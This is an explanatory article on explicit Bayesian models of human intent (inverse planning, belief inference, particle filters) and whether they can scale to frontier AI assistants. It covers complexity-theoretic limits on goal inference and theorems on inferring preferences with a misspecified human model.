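# Explicit Bayesian models of human intent, and whether they can scale to frontier AI systems

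## What an explicit Bayesian model of intent is

An explicit Bayesian model of intent is a mathematical description of how a person's goals lead to what they do and say, together with a procedure that calculates from their behaviour the probability of each goal they might have. Cognitive scientists use such models to explain how people understand one another. Some AI researchers want to build assistants around them, because an assistant has to work out what a person wants, and instructions rarely spell it out in full.

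The central idea is called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it with vision. An observer infers the goal that produced someone's actions by inverting planning, much as vision infers the scene that produced an image by inverting graphics. Both problems are ill-posed because many answers fit the same evidence. Many goals could explain the same walk down a corridor, for example, so the observer needs prior knowledge to choose among them. Computer scientists study a closely related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a numerical score for states of the world) from behaviour, usually under a fixed assumption about how people choose.

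Researchers disagree about whether the method can work for frontier systems, meaning general-purpose AI models or agents that are among the most capable of their time. These systems encounter far more kinds of goals and settings than appear in the mazes and block-stacking games where researchers developed much of the method.

### The four parts and Bayes' rule

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) represents the model as four probability distributions. Sampling from them in order would simulate a person pursuing a goal.

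- **Goal prior**, P(g): how likely each goal g is before the person has done anything.
- **Planning**, P(πₜ | sₜ₋₁, πₜ₋₁, g): how the person revises the plan π at step t, given the goal, the earlier plan and the state s of the world.
- **Action choice**, P(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, πₜ): which action a the person takes under that plan.
- **State change**, P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ): what the action does to the world.

The observer sees the states and the actions but neither the goal nor the plan. Bayes' rule recovers the goal:

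P(g | actions, states) ∝ P(actions, states | g) × P(g)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program computes the right-hand side for every goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. These probabilities, which take the evidence into account, are called the posterior. The likelihood, P(actions, states | g), takes the most computation, because the program has to plan on the person's behalf once for each goal. The set of goals the program considers is called the hypothesis space, and any goal outside it has probability zero whatever the person does.

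Something has to say how likely each action is, given a goal. This assumed rule is the human model, and the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal that starts with action a, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. Lower-cost actions are exponentially more likely. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the lowest-cost action becomes almost certain. Some versions use rewards instead of costs and drop the minus sign. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing β. A high value very closely fits people who take the shortest path but fits detours very badly, while a low value fits most behaviour moderately well and none of it closely.

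The goal prior matters as much as the action rule. In one of their examples, a woman walking down a street suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. If the prior allows only a single fixed goal, the only explanation for her path is that she acts erratically, which the model represents as a low β. A prior that allows goals to change adds the explanation that she changed her mind. If the prior also allows subgoals, she may have dropped off a letter and hurried on to her next errand.

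### A worked example with two goals

Suppose a person is heading for either place A or place B, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and β = 1. If the person starts to the left, the whole trip has a cost of 3 for A and 5 for B. If they start to the right, the cost is 5 for A and 3 for B. The person steps left.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of a trip that starts left | 3 | 5 |
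| Cost of a trip that starts right | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of a left step under this goal | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Posterior after one left step | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Posterior after two left steps | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The 0.88 comes from e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵). With equal priors, it is also the posterior for A. If the person steps left again and the costs are the same, the likelihoods multiply to 0.88 × 0.88 against 0.12 × 0.12, which raises the posterior for A to 0.98.

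The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With β = 0.5, the first step raises the probability of A only to 0.73, while with β = 2 it raises it to 0.98. If A had a prior of 0.1, one left step would raise its probability to 0.45 and two would raise it to 0.86. If the person is actually heading to a third place, also on the left, the calculation still returns 0.98 for A because the third place was not among the destinations considered.

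An assistant can act on these probabilities. At 0.88 it might ask before doing anything with serious consequences, and at 0.98 it might go ahead. Assistance games formalize this decision as a two-player game in which the human and the assistant share a reward that only the human knows at the start.

### Hidden beliefs

The example assumes that the person knows the relevant facts, but people often don't. In a series on value learning on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a cafe without knowing that it has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this will wrongly infer that they like walking, when they actually wanted a drink.

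The remedy is to infer beliefs along with goals. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) does this with Bayesian theory of mind, a model in which beliefs and desires together cause actions, so that both can be inferred from the actions. In its standard example, a hungry student is on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food trucks might park. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it, looks round the corner of a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. An observer concludes that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. A model that treats goals as visible destinations could not reach this conclusion, because the Mexican truck is nowhere in the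 scene.

The calculation has more factors than before. For a single action, the posterior over beliefs, desires, percepts and the situation is proportional to a product of four terms:

- the prior over initial beliefs, desires and situations;
- the chance of seeing what the student saw, given the situation (here, whatever lies in the line of sight);
- the chance of the new belief, given the old one and what the student saw;
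- the chance of the action, given the new belief and the desires, under the Boltzmann rule.

The formal name for this setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the planner sees only part of the state. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) represents the same setting by adding a belief-update step to the planning model. It measures costs from the state the agent believes to be true, and sums over the world states consistent with the evidence.

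Including beliefs enlarges the hypothesis space because each hypothesis is now a pair of a goal and a belief. Ten goals and ten possible beliefs give a hundred combinations. Each belief can also contain many probabilities. With five objects and ten possible places for each, there are 100,000 possible arrangements of the world, and a full belief assigns a probability to every one. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) instead gives each object a separate distribution over places, which takes only 50 numbers in this example. But such a belief cannot represent a link between objects, e.g. that the keys are wherever the wallet is.

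### Probabilistic programs and particle filters

Early models of this kind were Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how a fixed set of variables influence one another. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes two shortcomings of these networks. A network with a fixed number of nodes cannot model situations with different numbers of people, and it cannot represent inference about someone else's inference. A probabilistic program is code that describes a random process, from which a general inference engine computes posteriors. The modeller describes how causes produce observations, and the engine infers the causes from the observations. Such programs can represent inference about inference, but each situation still needs its own program.

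In the running example, Ali picks a bar after work, preferring good bars close to his workplace. Zoe wants to meet him but does not know where he works. Her part of the program contains a small program that models Ali, which she uses to guess his bar. If they meet, she uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about where he works, and this affects where she looks the next evening. Her second choice depends on an inference inside her model of Ali, which a single Bayesian network cannot express.

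These programs are also easy to get wrong. Chandra and colleagues write Zoe's search in WebPPL, a general probabilistic language, the way a programmer might first try. The code runs without errors and makes it nearly certain that the two meet, even though Zoe has no idea where Ali is. WebPPL does not record which agent makes which choice, so the reward for meeting shifts Ali's location as well as Zoe's decision. Their own language, memo, has special words for what an agent thinks and chooses, and it rejects the faulty version before running it.

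Exact inference in an explicit model can take a lot of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimate the amount as the number of goals, times the planning effort per step, times the number of steps. A particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo, avoids computing over every goal by keeping a small set of weighted hypotheses (the particles). After each action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that hypothesis. It then resamples, so that hypotheses with tiny weights tend to drop out and those with large weights tend to remain.

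Their version, which extends an earlier inverse planner called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, can also propose new goals as it observes more actions. Suppose a player is stacking lettered blocks to spell an unknown word. Once *i* sits on top of *n* and *k*, a word-completion model that takes little compute proposes "pink". The filter weights each new proposal by how well it explains all the actions so far, correcting for how likely the completion model was to propose it. If the player then puts *t* on top of *p*, the weight of "pink" drops sharply and resampling removes it, because someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to bury the *p* they needed next. Proposing goals this way saves computation, but the filter cannot infer a goal that the completion model never suggests, just as it cannot infer one outside the hypothesis space.

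### How reward models and language models differ

Developers of AI assistants mostly handle intent in other ways, commonly with a reward model trained on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a neural network to give the preferred answer the higher score. They usually model the chance that a rater prefers the first answer as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options, so reward modeling also includes a model of how people choose. But the network gives each answer a single score that pools many raters, whereas inverse planning would give probabilities over what a particular person wants now. Ordinary training also produces only one fitted network and doesn't show which other scorings would match the ratings equally well.

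A language model on its own maps text to more text. When prompted for what a user wants, it may output the correct answer, several readings, or even a percentage for each reading. But nobody has written down a list of goals or a rule linking goals to behaviour, and the model generates the percentages as text, without explicitly multiplying a prior by a likelihood. The computation inside the network may still approximate Bayesian inference, but even then an engineer cannot open the network and change the prior.

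A hybrid system can combine the two approaches by keeping the explicit Bayesian calculation and using a neural network for some of its parts. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* describes one in which a language model estimates how likely a person with a given plan would be to say a given sentence. For example, when someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant uses Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from the words and the plates, and fetches three of each. Without the plates, the posterior stays spread out, so the assistant has reason to ask how many.

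### What "scale" has to mean

The most obvious sense of scaling is handling more goals. In the stacking game, just 9 to 11 blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the number of goals may grow exponentially with some other feature of the task. Computation that is linear in the number of goals may then grow exponentially with that feature too. Scaling also means handling longer sequences of behaviour. A session with an assistant can run to thousands of actions, over which goals change and subgoals accumulate.

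Inverse planning also needs a model of what each action does. A maze comes with such a model, but someone has to build one for the Web. In *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Zhi-Xuan (2025) proposes a special-purpose planning language for describing web environments. Open-ended language adds requests that no designer listed in advance, and each must be interpreted in terms of goals and assigned a likelihood.

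More computing power lets a program evaluate more goals and plan further ahead for each, but it does not make the Boltzmann rule a more accurate description of how people choose. A method could therefore scale in every computational sense and still produce posteriors that are confident and wrong.

### Three answers

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, argues that engineers can make explicit models scale. The 2025 proposal uses the term "rational AI" for systems based on explicit probabilistic modelling, including models of humans and their goals. According to the proposal, such systems were historically too slow, but better planning algorithms and better software for probabilistic programs have changed that. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, presents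 its results as evidence that "rational AI engineering" is feasible. Zhi-Xuan contrasts these systems with assistants built on language models, which both the proposal and the research statement describe as unreliable at planning and at reasoning about other minds. The tests they cite for this were of models from 2025 and earlier.

One reason to use this approach is safety. An assistant can use a calibrated posterior to decide when to stop and ask. In a calibrated posterior, goals given a probability of 0.88 turn out to be right about 88% of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that several theories usually fit the same data, and that a system that settles on one of them will be overconfident and may do harm. The paper proposes keeping a posterior over all the theories that fit, with a preference for simpler ones. Its proposal is about modelling the world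 in general, but the same reasoning applies to goals.

The other benefit is that explicit models can be inspected, since the goals, priors and human model are written down where a person or a program can check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, proposes systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. Explicit models are well suited to this kind of verification. In February 2026 the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars posted a talk by Zhi-Xuan on engineering cooperative AI in this way. However, the guarantee holds only with respect to the model, and a posterior is generally calibrated only if the prior and the human model are about right.

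Others expect general learning to make explicit models unnecessary. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in human knowledge helped for a while, but methods that used more computation later did better. Sutton warns against building in simple ways of thinking about the contents of minds, and lists "multiple agents" among the examples. The essay does not discuss inferring goals, but the Boltzmann rule seems to be the kind of assumption it warns against. Inverse planning still partly fits Sutton's advice, because it uses search, which he recommends along with learning.

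In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a neural network to watch artificial agents in small grid worlds and predict what each would do next, without giving it any model of planning. In the simplest test, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed tendencies, and the network's predictions came close to those of the exact Bayesian calculation. The network had in effect learned a prior from the 1,000 agents in its training set and updated it on a handful of observations. They chose this approach partly for speed, because the network does the heavy computation during training and answers quickly afterwards. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports sceptics' worry that deep networks may solve such tasks by "shortcuts" that would fail elsewhere.

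The remaining answer is that the model of the human will be wrong no matter how much computing power is available. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate observe that the real relation between preferences and behaviour is far more complex than Boltzmann rationality or any of the other common models. A mismatch between the model used for inference and the process that produced the behaviour is called misspecification.

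Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sets aside the practical obstacles by supposing that the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of what that person wants, even approximately. Christiano calls this the "easy" goal inference problem and considers it wide open. Predicting the person perfectly only allows a system to imitate them perfectly. To help someone do better than they would alone, the system must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and the table does not include that information. Christiano thinks a crude model of error is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

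Accurate prediction also doesn't settle which account of a person is right. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slight error in how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer days correctly.

This objection also applies to general learning. Christiano argues that ordinary machine learning cannot supply the missing account of mistakes either, because it is trained to predict what people do, and data about what people do does not separate their values from their errors.

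## Complexity results on inferring goals

Christiano's argument assumes the observer has unlimited computing power. Real systems don't, and since the 1980s computer scientists have studied how much computation these problems require. The results closest to inverse planning come from Iris van Rooij's group of cognitive scientists at Radboud University Nijmegen. The group wanted to know whether people could be making this kind of inference, but its proofs apply to any observer, human or machine.

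### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory is the study of how the running time of the best possible algorithm for a problem grows with the size n of its input. In inverse planning, the input consists of the variables that describe the situation, the probabilities that link them, and the observed actions. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time grows as a fixed power of n (polynomial time), such as n², and intractable if it grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the difference with figures that imply a speed of 100,000 steps per second.

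| Input size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 400,000 years for the last entry.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, and most of the results below depend on this conjecture, written P ≠ NP. PSPACE includes all of NP and contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A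 PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE.

These labels describe the worst inputs. A problem may be hard only because of one feature of its input. It is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential growth is confined to that feature, so that the running time is at most f(k) × p(n), where k measures the feature, n is the size of the input, f is any computable function and p is a polynomial. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) gives the example of a salesperson who wants a short route through many cities. The problem is NP-hard in general but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle. It is still fairly easy if a few cities lie inside the ring formed by the outermost ones, and the number of these inner cities is the parameter.

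### Planning for each candidate goal

To calculate a likelihood, the observer has to work out what the person would do under each goal. This takes comparatively little computation if the person can see the whole state of the world. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that planning problems in which actions have uncertain outcomes can then be solved in polynomial time. It also proves that highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve these problems, so extra processors may do little to speed up planning for a single goal, though an observer can still plan for different goals on different processors.

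But "polynomial" here refers to the number of states. A room with 20 lamps, each on or off, has more than a million states, but describing it takes only 20 entries. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) covers worlds described this compactly, where the best policy provably cannot be computed in time polynomial in the size of the description. A usable description of an office or a website would also have to be compact.

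However, this hardness comes from planning optimally, which a model of a person does not have to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the person can do only a fixed amount of computation at each step, which limits the computation needed to model them. Such a model may also be more accurate than one that plans optimally, since people can't solve these problems exactly.

### Hidden beliefs

Planning becomes much harder when the planner sees only part of the state, as the student looking for a food truck did. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time solution, in their words, "even less likely" than for the NP-complete problems. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that when planning has no fixed end point, no algorithm can always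 determine whether a policy of a given quality exists, even with unlimited time. Some approximate versions of the question are also undecidable. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that fast algorithms for several variants are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one, and that for some variants they cannot.

These results affect an assistant in two ways. It may need to predict how someone with incomplete information will act, and it must itself plan with incomplete information because it never observes the user's goal. Even if an oracle supplied the posterior over goals, the assistant would still have to decide whether to help now, wait for more evidence or ask. This difficulty is inherent in assistance games and is one reason to use learned search in them instead of solving them exactly.

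### The number of goals

People usually pursue several goals at once. Someone who stops tying their shoelaces to scratch their chin is inefficient if tying the laces is their only goal, but not if they also want to relieve an itch. *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) therefore defines goal inference as finding the most probable combination of goals, given a sequence of actions and states. With 30 possible goals, each of which the person either has or lacks, there are more than a billion combinations.

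An earlier proof showed that this problem is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues extended the result to communication, where a sender chooses actions partly so that a receiver will infer something from them. In one of their examples, a driver at night signals to another driver that the other car's lights are off, while also trying to drive safely and stay on route. The receiver has to infer the sender's communicative goals, or message, without knowing the sender's other goals. The sender has to find actions that serve those other goals and also lead the receiver to the right message. They proved that both tasks are NP-hard by translating a known hard problem, deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, into a problem about senders and receivers.

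Inferring people's intentions is intractable even when they can have only a finite number of goals. The proof assumes that the receiver has a list of those goals, knows all the relevant probabilities and sees every action in full.

### Which restrictions help

The same group then looked for restrictions that make the task tractable. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) analysed inference from ordinary actions, and Zeppi and Blokpoel report the results. The first four rows of the table come from that work and the rest from van Rooij and colleagues. "Ambiguity" means 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most probable interpretation. "Options per goal" is the number of values a goal can take, such as the different drinks someone might want to fetch.

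| Task | What stays small | Tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Infer goals from actions | Number of goals, options per goal | Yes |
| Infer goals from actions | Ambiguity, options per goal | Yes |
| Infer goals from actions | Observed actions, available actions, number of goals | No |
| Infer goals from actions | Observed actions, available actions, options per goal | No |
| Interpret a message | Communicative goals, other goals | Yes |
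| Interpret a message | Ambiguity, other goals | Yes |
| Interpret a message | Ambiguity, communicative goals, number of actions | No |
| Compose a message | Communicative goals, other goals | No |
| Compose a message | Communicative goals, other goals, number of actions | Yes |

Surprisingly, a clear message is not enough to make inferring the sender's goals tractable. The receiver has to weigh each interpretation against every combination of other goals the sender might have, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of those goals. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to make the tests pass has sent a fairly clear message, but may also want to keep the interface stable, avoid new dependencies and finish by lunch. If the sender has no goal besides communicating, low ambiguity is sufficient.

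Composing a message is harder because the sender has to predict how the receiver would interpret each possible sequence of actions. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to check.

For open-ended assistants, the number of options per goal is probably the main difficulty. Every known tractability result for ordinary actions requires this number to be small, but a request to write a function or plan a holiday has an enormous number of acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. Limiting the number of observed actions, as in short interactions, doesn't make the problem tractable.

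Asking questions may help with ambiguity. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations and complexity analysis to study conversational repair, such as a listener asking what the speaker meant. As the title indicates, a simple form of repair can reduce the computation that interpretation requires.

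The positive results assume that the receiver sees every relevant action and state. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not hold when some actions or states are hidden. They also acknowledge that their model is given the relevant variables and probabilities, and that finding these may take a great deal of computation. The intractability results are more robust to hidden actions and states, because a general method for partly hidden situations would also have to handle fully visible ones.

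### Beliefs about beliefs

Many researchers suspected that reasoning about other minds is intractable because beliefs can be nested, as when Murat wonders what Ayla thinks he believes. Van de Pol and colleagues tested this in dynamic epistemic logic, which represents each person's beliefs as the set of worlds that person considers possible, instead of as probabilities. An event model lists the events that might have happened at one step and who could tell them apart. In a standard psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. The event model for the next step contains two events: the marble stays where it is, or Anne moves it to a box without Sally knowing.

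Van de Pol and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true after a series of such updates. In their proof, each update doubles the number of scenarios until the model contains every combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula. Nested statements about belief then represent "for every" and "there exists" in the formula.

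The proof uses nesting, but the problem is still NP-hard with a single agent and a single level of belief. Limiting both the number of event models, u, and the number of events in each, e, makes it tractable, but limiting only one does not. The number of possible worlds can grow by a factor of eᵘ, so two possible events at each of three steps multiply it by at most 8, while two at each of 30 steps can multiply it by more than a billion. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from reasoning about change in general rather than from anything specific to social reasoning. They left two combinations of restrictions unresolved, and nesting could still matter in those. Nesting may also be hard for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

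They think both numbers may often be small in everyday life, though they say this needs empirical research. In a session of several thousand actions, u would not be small unless the system grouped many actions into one update or discarded possibilities along the way.

### Why approximation is not a general solution

Discarding possibilities is a form of approximation, and defenders of Bayesian models of the mind have often replied to intractability results by saying that people only approximate the calculation. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximation alone does not make the problem tractable. Its example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, a calculation that many Bayesian models of cognition include. Finding that explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose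 probability is close to the highest. Finding an explanation whose probability is above a fixed threshold is also NP-hard, however low the threshold.

Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that computing posteriors is intractable in general, whether exactly or by sampling. A particle filter is a sampling method, so no fixed number of particles will be enough for every problem.

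Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference* distinguishes three meanings of "approximate": an answer that is almost as probable as the best one, an answer that resembles the best one, and a procedure that usually returns the best one. The difference matters to an assistant's designer. Suppose a user most probably wants a vegetarian dinner for six on Friday. A lunch for two on Monday might be almost as probable an inferred goal but useless to the user, while a steak dinner for six on Friday matches most of the details but may be very improbable.

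Approximation can succeed when combined with other restrictions. Kwisthout and van Rooij consider a network with many intermediate variables that nobody observes or needs to infer. The algorithm picks random values for these variables, finds the most probable explanation given those values, and repeats. It then outputs the explanation it found most often. Each repetition takes time proportional to at most cʷ × n, where n is the number of variables, c is the largest number of values a variable can take, and w is the treewidth, which is low when connections in the network are mostly local. With 1,000 two-valued variables, a treewidth of 3 gives 8,000 steps and 40 gives about 10¹⁵.

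The number of samples needed depends on how often the random values change which explanation wins. If one explanation wins in 90 per cent of cases, 15 samples are enough to identify it with 99 per cent confidence, by a standard bound. If it wins in 51 per cent, the same bound gives about 23,000 samples, and with narrower margins the required sample size can grow exponentially with the number of intermediate variables. Sampling is therefore efficient here if the network is mostly local, its variables have few values, and the unobserved details rarely change the winner.

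This also explains why programmers often find that approximate inference works well despite the theorems. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, the programmers are testing inputs for which the problem is tractable. If so, good results on small test problems are weak evidence about larger ones, unless the larger ones share the structure that makes the small ones tractable.

### What the theorems rule out

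If P ≠ NP, no method can be both fast and exactly right on every goal-inference problem. The theorems do not show how often the hard cases arise. Their proofs construct these cases from logical formulas, which people's behaviour may rarely resemble. A method could therefore fail on the constructed cases and still work on nearly everything users do.

The theorems also apply to neural networks. Van Rooij and colleagues write that "no algorithmic implementation of any type" can solve the unrestricted problems quickly, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024), in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences*, likewise apply the limit to natural and artificial systems. Training a network in advance does not avoid this limit, because if training and answering together take polynomial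 time, they amount to a polynomial-time algorithm, which the theorems cover (though this requires a slightly stronger conjecture if the training is random).

A language model that answers within seconds therefore cannot be computing the exact posterior for every set of goals and probabilities someone might give it. It may not need to, because the theorems concern the posterior under a particular model of the person, and a network could infer what a user wants without calculating that posterior. Explicit systems can also approximate the posterior, for example with a fixed number of particles. So anyone who rejects explicit models because exact inference is NP-hard still has to show that users produce the hard cases, or that neural networks handle those cases better.

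### How people manage

People infer one another's goals all day, quickly and mostly correctly. Van Rooij and colleagues take this as evidence that people are not solving the general, intractable problem, rather than as evidence that the problem is tractable. People may be solving a restricted version, and the tractability results suggest which restrictions to look for. One testable prediction is that people will slow down or make more mistakes when a sender has many goals of both kinds, or when many other goals coincide with an ambiguous message.

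Some evidence suggests that people take shortcuts. In the block-stacking experiment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the version of the particle filter that best matched people's guesses kept only two hypotheses at a time. When early moves seemed to spell the wrong word, people also held on to that guess longer than exact inference would. But the differences in fit were modest. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with human guesses, the particle filter scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and exact inference scored 0.31.

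If people are solving an easier problem, they may not be approximating Bayesian inference at all. In *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, Levy (2023) thinks that they are not, on a reasonable understanding of "approximation".

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike, which makes their goals easier to infer. Zeppi and Blokpoel compared this idea with the known tractability results. Norms could make actions less ambiguous, and habits could reduce the number of goals people pursue at once. But they found no social mechanism that clearly limits the number of options per goal, a limit that all the known tractability results for ordinary actions require. Even if two people share the same set of possible intentions, that set can be huge. Something else would have to pick out the few relevant ones,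 and nobody has a good general account of how people do this.

Restricting the problem can also go too far. Adolfi and colleagues warn against theories that become workable by assuming away the generality of the ability they are meant to explain. An assistant that considers only 20 possible goals may run quickly for the same reason, but it would be of little use for general purposes.

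## Theorems on inference with a wrong model of the human

A posterior that a system computes quickly can still be wrong, because it depends on the human model, and no simple rule describes people exactly. Several theorems on how much this mismatch matters seem at first to contradict one another. Some show that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inference, while another shows that a small error in the model causes only a small error in the result.

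### Two errors in the two-goal example

In the earlier example, a person was heading for place A or place B, with equal priors, and stepped left twice. A system that assumes β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.98. If the person is really much less reliable, with β = 0.25, they step left with probability 0.62 instead of 0.88 when they want A, and with probability 0.38 when they want B. The correct posterior is then 0.62² / (0.62² + 0.38²), which is 0.73. An assistant that acts without asking whenever its confidence exceeds 0.95 would therefore pursue the wrong goal in about 27 per cent of such cases, instead of 2 per cent.

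However, this error affects only the system's confidence. Each left step should multiply the odds on A by 1.65 and each right step should divide them by 1.65, but the system uses 7.39 in both cases. With either factor, the more likely goal is the one the person has stepped towards more often, and after enough steps that will be the right one.

A false belief does more damage. Suppose the person has β = 1 and wants B, but wrongly believes that B is on the left. They step left 88 per cent of the time. The system assumes that they know where the goals are, so each left step raises the probability it assigns to A. In ten steps, the person will typically step left about nine times, which puts the system's odds on A at almost 9 million to one. Further steps raise the odds on the wrong goal even more.

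The designer could add the hypothesis, with a prior of 0.1, that the person has the two directions mixed up. The posterior for A then levels off at 0.9, however long the person walks. Someone who wants A and knows the way acts exactly like someone who wants B and has the directions mixed up, so the system cannot tell them apart by observing more of the same behaviour. It would need other evidence, such as the person's reaction on arriving at A or their answer to a question.

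### Any behaviour fits any reward function

This ambiguity is a small example of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy π = p(R), which specifies an action for every situation. The observer knows the policy completely and must infer which pair produced it.

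An observer cannot identify a human's reward function from their policy alone, because every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R, one can choose a planner that ignores R and always outputs the observed policy π. However a system acts on its inference, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst loss possible.

The ambiguity between wants and mistakes can remain even if the observer sees the person in every possible environment. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Confusing a reward function with its double is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change what the person should do. Some other ambiguities can be resolved by observing an optimal agent in many environments.

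When many theories fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, using absurd pairs that fit the behaviour perfectly. For someone who keeps walking left to reach A, the pairs are as follows.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy | Zero everywhere | They want nothing and walk left anyway |
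| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever action the person takes, 0 for the rest | They want each step for its own sake and are perfectly rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever action the person takes, 0 for the rest | They hate each step and always choose the worst option |
| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward function, reversed | They want to avoid A and plan in exactly the wrong way |

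The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few extra lines to output the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table, so these pairs are among the simplest compatible ones.

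The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to contain information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to classify this effect as a mistake, quantify it, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible pair is longer, and they state this as a conjecture. Their other results also assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, because a contrived language could make any chosen pair the shortest.

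The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Reversing both halves of the sensible pair takes little more than two minus signs, so the result is almost exactly as simple. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone is competently pursuing A or incompetently avoiding it.

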